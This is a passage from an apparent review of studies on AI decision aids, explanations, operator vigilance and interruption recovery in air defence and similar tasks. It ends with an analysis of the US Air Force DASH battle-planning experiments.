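| Graph of the team's recent performance | 3, descriptive | 0 | +2 | 4.3 | 82.0 |

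People performed worst with the display of the agent's plan. A session contained roughly 113 dangerous missiles, so a loss of nine points means about ten more got through than without any help. The lines showed where the agent would aim next, which may have been little use to someone aiming by hand and added clutter to a busy screen. When the aiming agent was switched on, people with this display left it in control for longer than those who saw the missiles' paths, so showing people what the software will do can evidently encourage them to let it continue.

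Daronnat and colleagues conclude that descriptive displays worked better than prescriptive ones. They state the opposite in one sentence of the discussion, but the scores mostly support the conclusion. They also write that descriptive displays increased cognitive load. In the sessions with hand aiming, however, average workload was slightly lower with descriptive displays (55.9 out of 100) than with prescriptive ones (56.7), and none of the differences in workload was statistically significant.

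The result does not mean that explanations beat recommendations, because the experiment classed one kind of recommendation as descriptive. This was the priority numbers, which showed players which missile to hit first. The red squares were similar recommendations but were classed as prescriptive, and they produced the largest gain in threats hit. Each combination of level and type was also tested with only one display, so its score could depend on how well that display was drawn. The missile paths are the best evidence that an explanation can help, because they showed players why a missile was dangerous and left the choice of target to them.

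The experiment provides almost no evidence about awareness. Players rated their own awareness on a three-question version of SART, and the ratings did not differ significantly between displays. Showing missile paths improved both measures of shooting, but players rated their awareness lowest with that display. A few questions about where particular missiles would land could have shown whether the players understood more than they thought.

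### Whether a reason makes people check

In the planning experiments, explanations helped people reject bad advice, but research on other tasks is less encouraging. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which explanations often led people, including experts in their own field, to accept AI advice blindly. Under some conditions, explanations instead reduced over-reliance. Showing how confident the AI was helped more consistently, but only if the stated confidence was accurate.

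The results are probably disappointing because people often do not think about the explanation. Researchers have tried to make them think about it by showing the advice only after they have made their own decision, or after a delay. These methods reduce over-reliance, but people dislike them, and a forced wait would be hard to justify when a missile is approaching.

Small changes in an explanation can reverse its effect. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment in which participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. Software called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a short reason such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw both plus the age of the information, such as "1 hour".

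The short reason made people less complacent and improved their choice of routes, without raising their rated workload. The group that was also shown the age of the information did about as badly as the group given no reason, perhaps because they could not tell whether fog reported an hour ago still mattered. Both of these groups reported more trust in the software than the group given only the short reason, so an operator's stated trust is a poor sign that an explanation is working.

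In a second experiment, people could see information about both the old route and the new one. Reasons no longer helped anyone much, and they seemed to worsen the choices of people who described themselves as prone to complacency. A reason may be most useful when it gives people information they cannot otherwise see. For the example aircraft, "off the air lane" would add little if the map already showed the lane, but "identity rests on one transponder reply" would be new information.

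### Answers from a chatbot

A language model can also answer an operator's questions about an alert. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, using alerts about cyber attacks on drone networks. The 57 participants, who all had some experience of AI, checked the alerts after the event, so nobody was dealing with an approaching drone. Each judged 20 alerts, of which the detection software had classified 14 correctly and six wrongly.

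One group saw only the software's verdict. A second group had a dashboard that showed, for example, which measurements counted most towards the verdict and what would have changed it. A third could ask a chatbot about the same analyses. Participants made one judgement before using their display and another afterwards.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgements that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
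| Correct first judgements that people kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final judgements that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations made people more accurate overall, but a person who accepted every verdict would have scored 70 per cent. If each judgement was a choice between accepting and rejecting a verdict, the averages imply that people accepted 76 per cent of the correct verdicts without an explanation and about 93 per cent with either kind of explanation. They accepted about 70 per cent of the wrong verdicts with no explanation or with the dashboard, and 80 per cent with the chatbot. On these figures, explanations led people to accept more of the correct verdicts but not to reject more of the wrong ones.

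The chatbot and the dashboard drew on the same evidence, so the difference in results probably comes from how they presented it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made the verdict easier to accept, while the dashboard left people to inspect the data. They also arranged the alerts so that the software was sometimes confident and wrong, so people could not rely on its confidence alone. The size of the difference is uncertain because the test statistics for agreement and for keeping a correct judgement seem too large for 57 people whose scores varied so much. The analysis may have counted each person several times.

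### Showing the situation before the advice

If people don't examine an explanation of the AI's answer, designers could show them the situation first and let them judge it. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, with online volunteers who decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Everyone examined six charts of the proposed landing, made a decision, learned the AI's verdict and could then change their mind. Some participants first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms near the landing site and the angle of entry, all of which the AI also used.

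In one phase of the experiment, the AI was right only 60 per cent of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. People who had seen information about the weather agreed with its wrong verdicts significantly less often, but they also reported more effort and mental demand.

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, then compared context with explanation by adding one group that received a one-sentence reason with the AI's verdict and another that received both the reason and the context. People made the right final decision about 70 per cent of the time without either, and about 80 per cent with context, a reason or both. The differences among these last three groups were not significant. People with only the reason were somewhat more likely to change their decision to match the AI's.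 Those who had seen the context were better at identifying the conditions in which the AI failed.

In air defence, the equivalent of context would be the air lanes, the weather and the state of the IFF equipment (which the watch on Gettysburg did not know), all shown before the aid proposes an identity.

Several features of the Mars task made it easier than responding to an air raid. Participants had no time limit, and they all made a decision before seeing the advice, so even the group given neither context nor reasons had already assessed the landing. When the AI was wrong, the reasons it gave cited charts that contradicted its verdict or were ambiguous, so an attentive reader could find the mistake. An operator would not have that help if an AI aid gave a plausible justification for misidentifying an airliner.

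The researchers took the data for two of the four groups from their earlier experiments, so chance differences between those volunteers and the later ones could have affected the comparison. They also counted agreement between a person and the AI as "shared situation awareness", but two parties can agree without either knowing much, and the researchers did not ask factual questions like SAGAT's in either study.

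### Support before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea on 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose another airport when they could not reach their destination. A tablet showed the surrounding airports in a table, with their runways, weather, distance and the fuel that would remain on arrival. It came in four versions, each used by eight pilots:

- **No AI.** The table appeared in an emergency, without advice.
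- **Recommendations.** In an emergency, the software ranked the airports and marked up to three as its choices. Yellow and red highlights showed where an airport barely met a requirement or failed it.
- **Continuous support.** The table was available throughout the flight, with highlights on possible problems such as a wet runway. In an emergency, the software adjusted the highlights but recommended nothing.
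- **Both.** Pilots had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The software used a scoring formula, not machine learning, but the formula had so many factors that pilots could not easily work out why one airport scored higher than another.

In the scenario that tested over-reliance, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The AI ranked Hanover first, an airport with good weather and connections. The ranking did not account for other Hamburg-bound flights, which would also divert to Hanover and fill it. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table.

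| | Without continuous support | With continuous support |
|---|---|---|
| Without recommendations | 1 of 8 chose Hanover | 4 of 8 |
| With recommendations | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

All the pilots who chose Hanover had failed to consider the traffic. Recommendations alone made this error significantly more common than no AI did. Adding recommendations raised the number of errors from one to six among pilots who had not had continuous support earlier, but lowered it from four to three among those who had. The groups were very small, and a difference such as six against three could easily be due to chance.

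Continuous support also caused its own problem. The software marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which would have been a good choice. Pilots knew these runways were safe, but some still found the red hard to ignore and considered Hanover instead. Highlights meant to inform pilots had in effect become recommendations. An air defence display that coloured every missing transponder reply red might similarly push operators towards treating a track as hostile.

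The effect on speed varied with the emergency. After an engine failure, pilots with both continuous support and recommendations decided 119 seconds faster on average than pilots without AI. Those with continuous support alone were 99 seconds faster. Those with recommendations alone were 85 seconds faster, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference was also just short of significant (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots with both had already chosen Casablanca as the place to divert to in an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with only the recommendation had to start checking it when it appeared.

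This is promising for long engagements because it gives operators a use for lulls. An aid could help them decide in advance which tracks and directions would matter in a raid, so that they could compare a later recommendation with a judgement they had already made. But preparation can go out of date. During the several minutes the pilots spent dealing with the engine failure, the aircraft moved and their earlier picture of the situation became less useful. In the Hamburg scenario, they had prepared for an urgent landing but had to find a convenient airport instead.

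Pilots said the most useful feature was having all the information in one place, and 30 of the 32 mentioned it. Even the version without AI provided this feature. Zhang and colleagues analysed what the pilots said aloud and which airports they considered, but they did not test what the pilots knew about the situation.

### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers, like air defence operators, watch many aircraft on one display, so their reactions to explanations are relevant here. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. Software proposed how to reroute aircraft that were going to pass too close to each other. One display showed only the new routes, the instructions to give and their order. The other added a heat map that showed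 in green where controllers could safely send an aircraft and in red where it would come too close to another.

The researchers estimated mental workload from brain activity, using electrodes on the scalp. Workload was significantly lower with the heat map, but the heat map accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The controllers were also more willing to use the software when it included the heat map.

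In interviews, the experienced controllers nevertheless preferred the plain solution. They warned that the heat map could clutter the display, hide important information and narrow their attention. They thought it was better suited to training and planning than to live traffic. Students liked the heat map better, and both groups thought the tools would be most useful if they could call them up on demand when the work was complex.

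The lower workload is hard to interpret, because the heat map could have made the solution easier to check or could have reassured controllers so that they checked less. Having the software propose some unsafe routes would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but Cartocci and colleagues report no such test. Their questionnaire included an item on situation awareness, but they give no result for it. Each controller completed only one measured scenario with each display.

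Earlier research that the paper discusses found that controllers mainly wanted an explanation when the AI's solution conflicted with their own judgement or when they had to document a decision. They often did not need one when the AI agreed with them. Attaching explanations only to signals of disagreement, like those in the Dutch naval system, would therefore save reading time, provided operators had made their own assessment. It would not help when the operator and the software made the same mistake.

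### What happens when the messages are mixed

The table compares the effects in the experiments that tested an addition to a display. "Not reported" means the published account contains no usable result.

| Experiment | What the researchers added | Awareness | Workload | Decision time | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply robot | Forecasts, beside actions and reasons | Better, but only about the robot | No change | Not reported | Not tested |
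| Mission planning, first study | Reasons and forecasts, beside plans | Not reported | No rise | No rise | Less |
| Target classifier | Sensor accuracy and uncertainty | Not reported | Higher | Longer | Not reported, but more correct classifications |
| Convoy, first experiment | A short reason, beside a new route | Not reported | No rise | Not reported | Less |
| Missile-defence game | Six visual explanations | No significant difference in self-ratings | No significant difference | Not reported | Not reported |
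| Drone network alerts | A dashboard or a chatbot, beside a verdict | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | About the same with the dashboard, probably more with the chatbot |
| Mars landing | Context, a reason or both, beside a verdict | Not tested directly | Higher mental demand | Longer | Tended to be less |
| Airline diversions | Recommendations alone, compared with no AI | Not tested | Not reported | Tended to be shorter in one of three emergencies | More |
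| Air traffic conflicts | A heat map, beside a solution | Not reported | Slightly lower | Not reported | Not tested |

Of the columns that matter, the awareness column has the fewest entries. Only the robot experiment has published results from factual questions, and those questions were about the robot. In the other experiments, the main evidence that people understood more is indirect, because it comes from their better decisions.

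None of these experiments varied alerts, recommendations and explanations independently. The Mars study came closest for explanations, because it tested context and reasons separately and together, but every participant received the AI's verdict. The diversion study tested continuous support and recommendations separately and together, but its recommendations came with highlights that also served as reasons, so the effects of advice and explanation cannot be separated. The missile game experiment tested the aiming agent and a visual explanation separately and together, but the agent took over the aiming instead of giving advice.

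The diversion results show why testing each message separately is not enough. Pilots with both recommendations and continuous support made fewer errors than pilots with either one alone. If the two effects had simply added up, pilots with both would have made more errors, so a designer who had tested the features separately would have expected the combination to be the worst version.

Most of these tasks also presented one decision at a time. The pilots had one emergency, and the volunteers had one probe to land. Only the missile game made people divide their attention among fast-moving threats, and its explanations were drawings that needed little or no reading. None of the studies measured what happens when an operator opens an explanation of one track while alerts about 14 others are waiting.

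## Studies lasting hours, and recovery from interruptions

After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Vane asked how a crew could be alert at the right moment after almost a full day of boredom. We can't answer his question from most of the trials and experiments described so far, because they tested people for less than an hour at a time. Other researchers have measured how attention declines during long, quiet watches, what people miss when a call or another task takes them away from the display, and which messages help them catch up.

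### How attention declines during a watch

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how well people detect occasional signals as a watch goes on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth first studied it systematically in radar operators during the Second World War, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025). *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decrement usually begins within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, and that half of the decline occurs in the first 15.

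Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this research in *The vigilance decrement*. They cite a meta-analysis of 138 test conditions, which found that people became worse at telling signals from other events in most conditions. The average effect size was 0.71, which researchers usually class as medium to large. This figure compares the loss with the random variation in people's scores, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of missed aircraft.

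People may report fewer signals because they have become less able to recognise them, or because they now want more evidence before reporting one. Suppose an operator starts a watch by reporting 84 per cent of suspicious changes and wrongly reporting 16 per cent of harmless ones. In the standard model of signal detection, a 20 per cent loss of sensitivity would change those figures to 79 and 21 per cent. An operator who kept the same sensitivity but became more cautious might report 69 per cent of the suspicious changes and 7 per cent of the harmless ones.

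Klein and Feltmate find good evidence that people become more cautious. The evidence that they lose sensitivity is more disputed, partly because people in these experiments make so few false reports. Extra caution can then reduce only the correct reports, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. People who stop looking for a while produce a similar pattern.

A clearer display could help an operator who has become less able to see a change, but one who has become too cautious about reporting may need to know that an attack is now more likely. Klein and Feltmate describe one explanation for this growing caution, that people gradually match how often they report signals to how often signals occur. A long lull could therefore make an air defence operator reluctant to report the first hostile tracks of a raid.

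Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Feedback is scarce in a real lull, because an operator may never learn whether a doubtful aircraft was harmless. An aid could supply some by reporting later that the aircraft had landed at a civilian airport.

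### Why watching is tiring

One group of theories holds that people tire even when almost nothing happens because watching is hard work. The operator has to keep comparing what is on the screen with what a threat would look like, and this uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Helton and Russell (2015) contrast this view with theories of boredom, in which the task gives people too little to do and their attention drifts.

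Researchers also disagree about how far laboratory results apply to real work. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes Peter Hancock's view that dull laboratory displays cause much of the decline in vigilance by boring people and taking away their sense of control. Joel Warm and his colleagues had earlier argued that automation makes a decline more likely, however good the display, because it turns operators into monitors. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but say its cause remains unexplained.

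If monitoring exhausts operators, they need rest during lulls, and an aid that takes over some of the watching would help. If it bores them, they need something worthwhile to do, and the same aid could make matters worse. A short break makes sense in either case, provided somebody else is watching.

Lack of sleep makes the decline faster. Researchers often measure its effects with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a button as soon as a timer appears. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects after partial or total sleep loss, even in three-minute tests. A crew that has slept badly could therefore be slow from the start of a watch. But the task measures simple reactions, so it can't show how well a tired naval or air defence operator would understand the air situation.

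### Four hours with very little to do

Two experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came closer to the length of a real watch. The first, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), gave 30 people a four-hour simulated mission. Each supervised four uncrewed vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The automation did most of the detailed planning and prompted participants to decide on a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They sat in groups of three, with food, phones and the internet within reach, while cameras recorded what they did.

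The mission required less than 2 per cent of the operators' time, or about four and a half minutes, but they were busy for 11.4 per cent because they created extra searches and revised plans unnecessarily. They were busy for about the same share of time however often the automation prompted them for a decision. Their full attention to the display declined until the third hour and then levelled off.

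People who did more found targets and destroyed hostile ones sooner, but they also disrupted the automation's tracking and answered a simulated command centre's factual questions about the mission less accurately. The correlation between busy time and accuracy was −0.50. This complicates the argument that engagement preserves awareness, because people can be busy with a system without learning more about the situation. However, the correlation doesn't show which came first, and people who had lost track of the mission may have done more to catch up.

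Hart's second-best performer ignored the display for about 45 per cent of the session but kept switching back to it in a regular cycle. This person did about as well as the best performer, who was distracted only 10 per cent of the time. The second MIT experiment tested whether prompts could get other people to switch in the same way.

Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, gave nine students two four-hour sessions on a similar mission, one with prompts and one without. The prompts were doorbell-like chimes played through headphones. They became more and less frequent in a preset cycle, regardless of the mission or what the participant was doing.

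| | Hart | Mkrtchyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 9 |
| Busy time the mission required | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Actual busy time | 11.4% | 14.6% |
| Full attention to the display | 34% | 64% |
| Attention divided with something else | 22% | 24% |
| No attention to the display | 44% | 12% |

The chimes had no measurable benefit. Performance scores were somewhat lower with them, though not significantly, and attention and busy time hardly changed. Some participants were confused to hear a prompt to pay attention when they had already been working with the display for some time. Like Mackworth's encouragement, the chimes were a general prompt to concentrate and did not direct people to anything specific.

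Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that the prompts may still suit people who are easily distracted. They cite the least attentive participant, who looked at the display more often when chimes were more frequent and scored above the group average in the session with chimes. But he scored lower in that session than in the one without chimes, and he was above average only with chimes because the group's average was lower by a larger amount than his score. The session with chimes was also his first, so lack of practice could explain his lower score.

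The question remains open because the sample was small and the participants were unusually attentive. Hart's participants would have been a better test of the prompts, since they ignored the display for almost four times as much of the session. The difference between the groups may be partly chance, but the nine students were also less prone to boredom than the average American. Money could also have contributed, since the students earned $200 a session, compared with $125 in Hart's study, and fewer people were competing for the same $250 prize.

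In the second experiment, students paid full attention for about 70 per cent of the first session and 58 per cent of the second. Several explained that they now knew the system and could watch it less and still feel they were meeting the mission's objectives. Operators might come to feel the same about a reliable AI aid. However, Mkrtchyan and colleagues did not plant errors in the automation, so the result doesn't show whether the students had become less likely to notice one.

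### Changes that people miss

A break can restore an operator's attention, but the air situation keeps changing in the meantime. People are bad at spotting what has changed, which psychologists call change blindness. A sudden movement or a new symbol normally catches the eye, but someone who was looking elsewhere at the time has to compare the present display with a memory of the earlier one, and that memory contains few details.

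In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John describe an experiment in which students watched 13 or 40 aircraft on a simplified naval display. The students had to find the most threatening changes, both during normal monitoring and after a minute of mental arithmetic. With only the map and data about each aircraft, they identified 34 per cent of the critical changes. They had expected to do much better, and their confidence fell by 26 per cent after they tried the task.

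Operators who are overconfident in this way may see little reason to check a list of alerts after a radio call, or to ask a colleague what has happened, because they expect to notice any important change.

### Five ways to catch up

In a second experiment, reported in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes compared ways of helping people recover from interruptions. They divided 35 members of the public among five displays. Each person monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, with an average of 36 significant changes in each. These included new aircraft, sudden descents, departures from an air lane and aircraft coming within 75, 50 or 25 miles of the ship.

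In each scenario, the screen went blank five times without warning while the aircraft kept moving. Three of the interruptions lasted 30 seconds and two lasted 120 seconds. Participants reported a change by selecting the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed, such as its altitude. One group had only the map and a panel of data about the selected aircraft, and the other four groups each had an additional aid.

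| Aid | What it did | Missed changes | Wrong attribute reported | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Showed only the current situation | Many | Fewer than with markers | 17 s while watching, 23 s after an interruption |
| Replay | Replayed events since the last interruption at 20 times normal speed | Many | Fewer than with markers | 22 s while watching, 32 s after an interruption |
| Replay with markers | Marked changed aircraft during the replay | Fewer | Fewer than with markers | Slower than the change table |
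| Markers | Put a red triangle on each changed aircraft, with a sound | Few | Most | Slower than the change table |
| Change table | Listed each change with its time, aircraft and a short description, with a sound | None | Fewest | 1 s while watching, 10 s after an interruption |

The change table, called CHEX (Change History EXplicit), cut the average response time by 57 per cent compared with no aid. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map, so users did not have to search for it. Users rated their workload lower with the table or the markers than with the other displays.

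Markers reduced misses but led to the most errors, because a red triangle showed which aircraft had changed without showing how. Participants could tell from an aircraft's position that it had just crossed the 50-mile ring, but if it had descended, they saw only its present altitude and often had to guess. One line of text, such as "descending", removed the need to guess. When an alert only marks an aircraft, the operator still has to find out what happened, and may not have time to do so during a surge.

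Replay let people watch the events they had missed, but they overlooked changes in the replay just as they did in real time. Replaying a 120-second interruption at 20 times normal speed also takes six seconds, during which the current situation keeps changing. People with the basic replay responded more slowly than those with no aid, but they used it about 30 times per scenario and did not use it less with experience. A designer who judged the aids by how often people used them could therefore have chosen one that slowed their responses.

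The size of the table's advantage depends partly on the task, because participants had to name the attribute that had changed, which the table showed. They could report a descent correctly without considering whether the aircraft was an airliner approaching an airport. The experiment is strong evidence that the table helps people perceive changes, but it did not test comprehension or projection. The software also detected changes without error, and each display had only about seven users.

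The response times exclude the interruption, and no display can recover the time lost during it. An aircraft flying at 360 knots covers 12 nautical miles in a 120-second interruption. If the operator then responds in 10 seconds instead of 23, the aircraft travels 1.3 nautical miles less before the response. For a fast aircraft close to the ship, an alert that cuts the interruption short would help more than a good summary afterwards.

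### When the operator has other work

Air defence operators do more than report changes. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) gave a similar table to 25 of 51 students. All 51 also had to classify aircraft, judge how soon each threat would arrive and fire missiles at hostile aircraft. Each student completed 16 four-minute scenarios in which some aircraft turned hostile.

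The table did not help students notice critical changes. They missed 14.9 per cent of the changes with it and 13.2 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students with the table also rated the task as more mentally demanding (7.2 out of 10, against 6.3 without it) and let significantly more hostile aircraft hit the ship.

Eye tracking showed that students with the table were more likely to look at a changed aircraft, or at its entry in the table, and still fail to react. They spent only 2.4 per cent of their time looking at the table, but Vallières and colleagues think it hindered the students by adding to a load that was already close to their limit.

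The contents of the table may have contributed. The table in the earlier experiment listed only significant changes and made a sound for each, while this one listed every change silently. Each scenario had 33 changes, about one every seven seconds, and only eight were critical, so a student who read an entry usually learned nothing useful.

However, unfiltered contents can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, Vallières and colleagues gave the same table to other students whose only task was to detect critical changes, and this time it helped. They conclude that such an aid works only if the user has attention to spare. But the students with several tasks were not interrupted, so the experiment did not test the table after an interruption, when it should be most useful.

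In a Dutch experiment, *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018), 22 students monitored nine readings from a system that holds a ship in position. Half of the scenarios included an unrelated task of about two minutes, which ended with an alarm. The students then had to decide what to do about the ship. In some scenarios, an arrow beside a reading showed that it had risen or fallen significantly.

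| | Correct decisions | Time for a correct decision | Rated effort (0–150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 49.6 |
| No interruption, with arrows | 70% | About 15 s | 52.7 |
| Interruption, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 78.6 |
| Interruption, with arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67.3 |

After an interruption, the arrows restored accuracy to about the level of people who had watched throughout. Without an interruption, they gave no benefit, and the apparent drop in accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent was not statistically significant. Van der Kleij and colleagues also write that the arrows raised workload when there was no interruption, but the difference was three points on a 150-point scale, and they report no separate test of it.

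These arrows worked better than the red triangles, probably because they carried more information. An arrow beside "wave height" showed which reading had changed and in which direction. It was almost as informative as a line of text and quicker to read.

Together, the experiments support showing a summary of changes when an operator returns to the display and keeping it out of the way during busy monitoring. The software would need to detect when the operator had been away. It could use a long gap in console activity, but an operator who has touched nothing for two minutes may have been studying the map. A button for calling up the summary would avoid this problem, although operators who overestimate what they noticed might not press it.

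### Principles for regaining awareness

St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, divide recovery into four stages. The operator prepares for the interruption if there is warning, then remembers what he or she was doing, finds out what has changed, and works out what the changes mean. The first stage is where letting operators choose the moment of an interruption helps. Their design principles mainly concern the third:

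1. Software should detect changes automatically, because people do it so poorly. Simple rules can be enough, such as a warning when an aircraft leaves its air lane.
2. It should announce changes unobtrusively, since a window that covers the map interrupts the operator again.
3. It should provide an overview that the operator can sort by urgency or by aircraft, so that a minor change does not delay the discovery of a serious one.
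4. It should keep clutter off the map but let the operator reach the details easily.

The second and fourth principles can conflict with the need to make an urgent change obvious. St. John and Smallman accept that the right balance depends on the moment. In another of their experiments, people supervising a mission did better when new messages appeared on the map immediately than when they had to open them. Someone returning from an interruption mainly needs to catch up, so it may be worth cluttering the map with extra symbols for a short time.

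Listing changes does little to help with the second stage. In the Dutch experiment, people with arrows decided as accurately after an interruption as people who had never looked away, but still took nine seconds longer. Van der Kleij and colleagues think people needed this time to remember what they had been doing. On an air defence display, a note such as "you were identifying this track; radio warning not yet sent" might shorten the delay by reminding the operator of the unfinished task as well as the change.

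An explanation could help most at the last stage, because an operator may know that an aircraft has left its lane without knowing what that implies. Neither the change table nor the arrows included such an explanation. An AI aid could attach an explanation to the few changes that altered an aircraft's threat rating and leave the rest as single lines.

### Handing over the watch

A change of watch creates a similar but harder problem because the relief operator, unlike an operator returning from a two-minute interruption, has no memory of the earlier situation. In the interruption experiments, the same person always returned to the same task, so the results can't show how quickly a relief operator develops situation awareness.

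Besides a list of recent changes, the new operator needs to know at handover which identifications are doubtful, what evidence they rest on, which aircraft the crew has already warned and which equipment is unreliable. The watch on Gettysburg did not know about the ship's IFF fault. An aid could keep such facts in a short standing summary. Researchers could test the summary by asking SAGAT questions a few minutes after the handover, once the new operator has had time to look at the display.

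### The length of the studies

Few of the experiments on awareness and decision aids last anything like as long as a real engagement or an eight-hour naval watch.

| Study | Length of one session or scenario |
|---|---|
| Hart; Mkrtchyan and colleagues | 4 hours |
| Trial of the HAIL alert manager | 35 minutes |
| Baseline tests for the TADMUS display | About 25 minutes |
| Dutch trial of adaptive automation | About 20 minutes |
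| St. John and colleagues' comparison of change aids | 15 minutes |
| Van der Kleij and colleagues | About 5 minutes |
| Vallières and colleagues | 4 minutes |

The two four-hour experiments covered only the quiet part of an engagement, with a handful of targets and no surge. Their participants were not military crews on watch, although some of Hart's had military experience. The shorter studies covered busy periods, but their participants started fresh and expected something to happen. None of the studies in the table included a surge after hours of quiet, when an operator is likely to be least attentive and most used to the aid being right.

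A longer trial could measure this by presenting equally difficult 15-minute surges in the first and fourth hours, with SAGAT questions during each. Only half of the operators would have the AI aid. If awareness fell more between the surges among those with the aid, hours of using it would be the likely cause. The trial could also include one wrong recommendation in each surge, to show whether operators still checked the aid's advice as carefully in the fourth hour as in the first.

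## Exercises, operator interviews and field reports on AI decision aids

Since 2025, armed forces have tested newer AI with their own personnel, in settings closer to real operations than most laboratories. The US Air Force has measured how quickly software can produce recommendations. In a Swedish study, researchers asked radar operators what an AI should show them, and a Brazilian study shows how long a language model takes to explain its output on a computer with no internet connection.

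### The DASH experiments

Air battle managers watch aircraft on a radar display and decide which aircraft and weapons to use against a target. In the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), teams of programmers, mostly from private companies, spend two weeks building AI tools for air battle managers.

The first DASH took place in April 2025. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software. The software identified which actions against an object were possible, permitted and desirable.

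In the second, held in July 2025, the software recommended weapons for targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes 45-minute practice runs. When an order to deal with a target arrived, the software ranked the available weapons and often gave its reasons, so battle managers often saw a new event, a recommendation and an explanation together. They were planning attacks, not defending against a raid, although the available weapons included missile defence batteries and destroyers.

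In the third experiment, in September 2025, the software wrote whole plans, which the Air Force calls courses of action. A plan might send a bomber along a particular route with refuelling and jamming support. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, linked tools from different companies so that one identified objects, another matched weapons to them and a third wrote the plans.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI, or AI alone | Errors |
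|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid options | AI about the same as people |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially about the same as people |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% of human plans viable; 97% for the best AI tool |
| MASH | One order in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six orders in the same time, by one officer's account | No figure given |

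### What the speed figures leave out

The Air Force's speed figures for DASH 2 measure different things. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten plans in eight seconds, while humans produced three in 16 minutes, which makes the software 120 times faster at producing a set of plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of 400 times, which accounts for the number of plans.

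All three figures leave out the time a person needs to check the result. If a battle manager spent one minute reviewing each of the ten AI plans, the whole process would be less than twice as fast as planning by hand. The crew would have ten plans to choose from instead of three, but would have spent most of their time reviewing them.

Checking matters because, according to Claude, not all of the plans would have worked, and the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. A battle manager can reject an absurd plan at a glance, but has to know the sensors and the weather to notice this kind of mistake. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's caution with the enthusiasm of an official press release from a few days earlier.

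The DASH 3 results look much better for the AI, but they compare the best of several tools with the typical human result. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best tool's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for people's. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had also deliberately put the human participants under stress and set them problems outside their normal training. They had about 20 pages of background to absorb, and some forgot or misremembered it. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

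The company behind the best tool had also prepared the data carefully, reformatting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. A crew in a real raid would get new information in whatever form it arrived. The 97 per cent figure also does not show that the developers had solved the weather problem, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers introduced events such as airfield closures by hand.

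Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The published figures omit how many plans were viable after a person had reviewed the AI's suggestions, which is the result that would matter most to a commander. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the suggestions "80% solutions" and a good starting point. It is unknown whether operators usually found and fixed the remaining problems.

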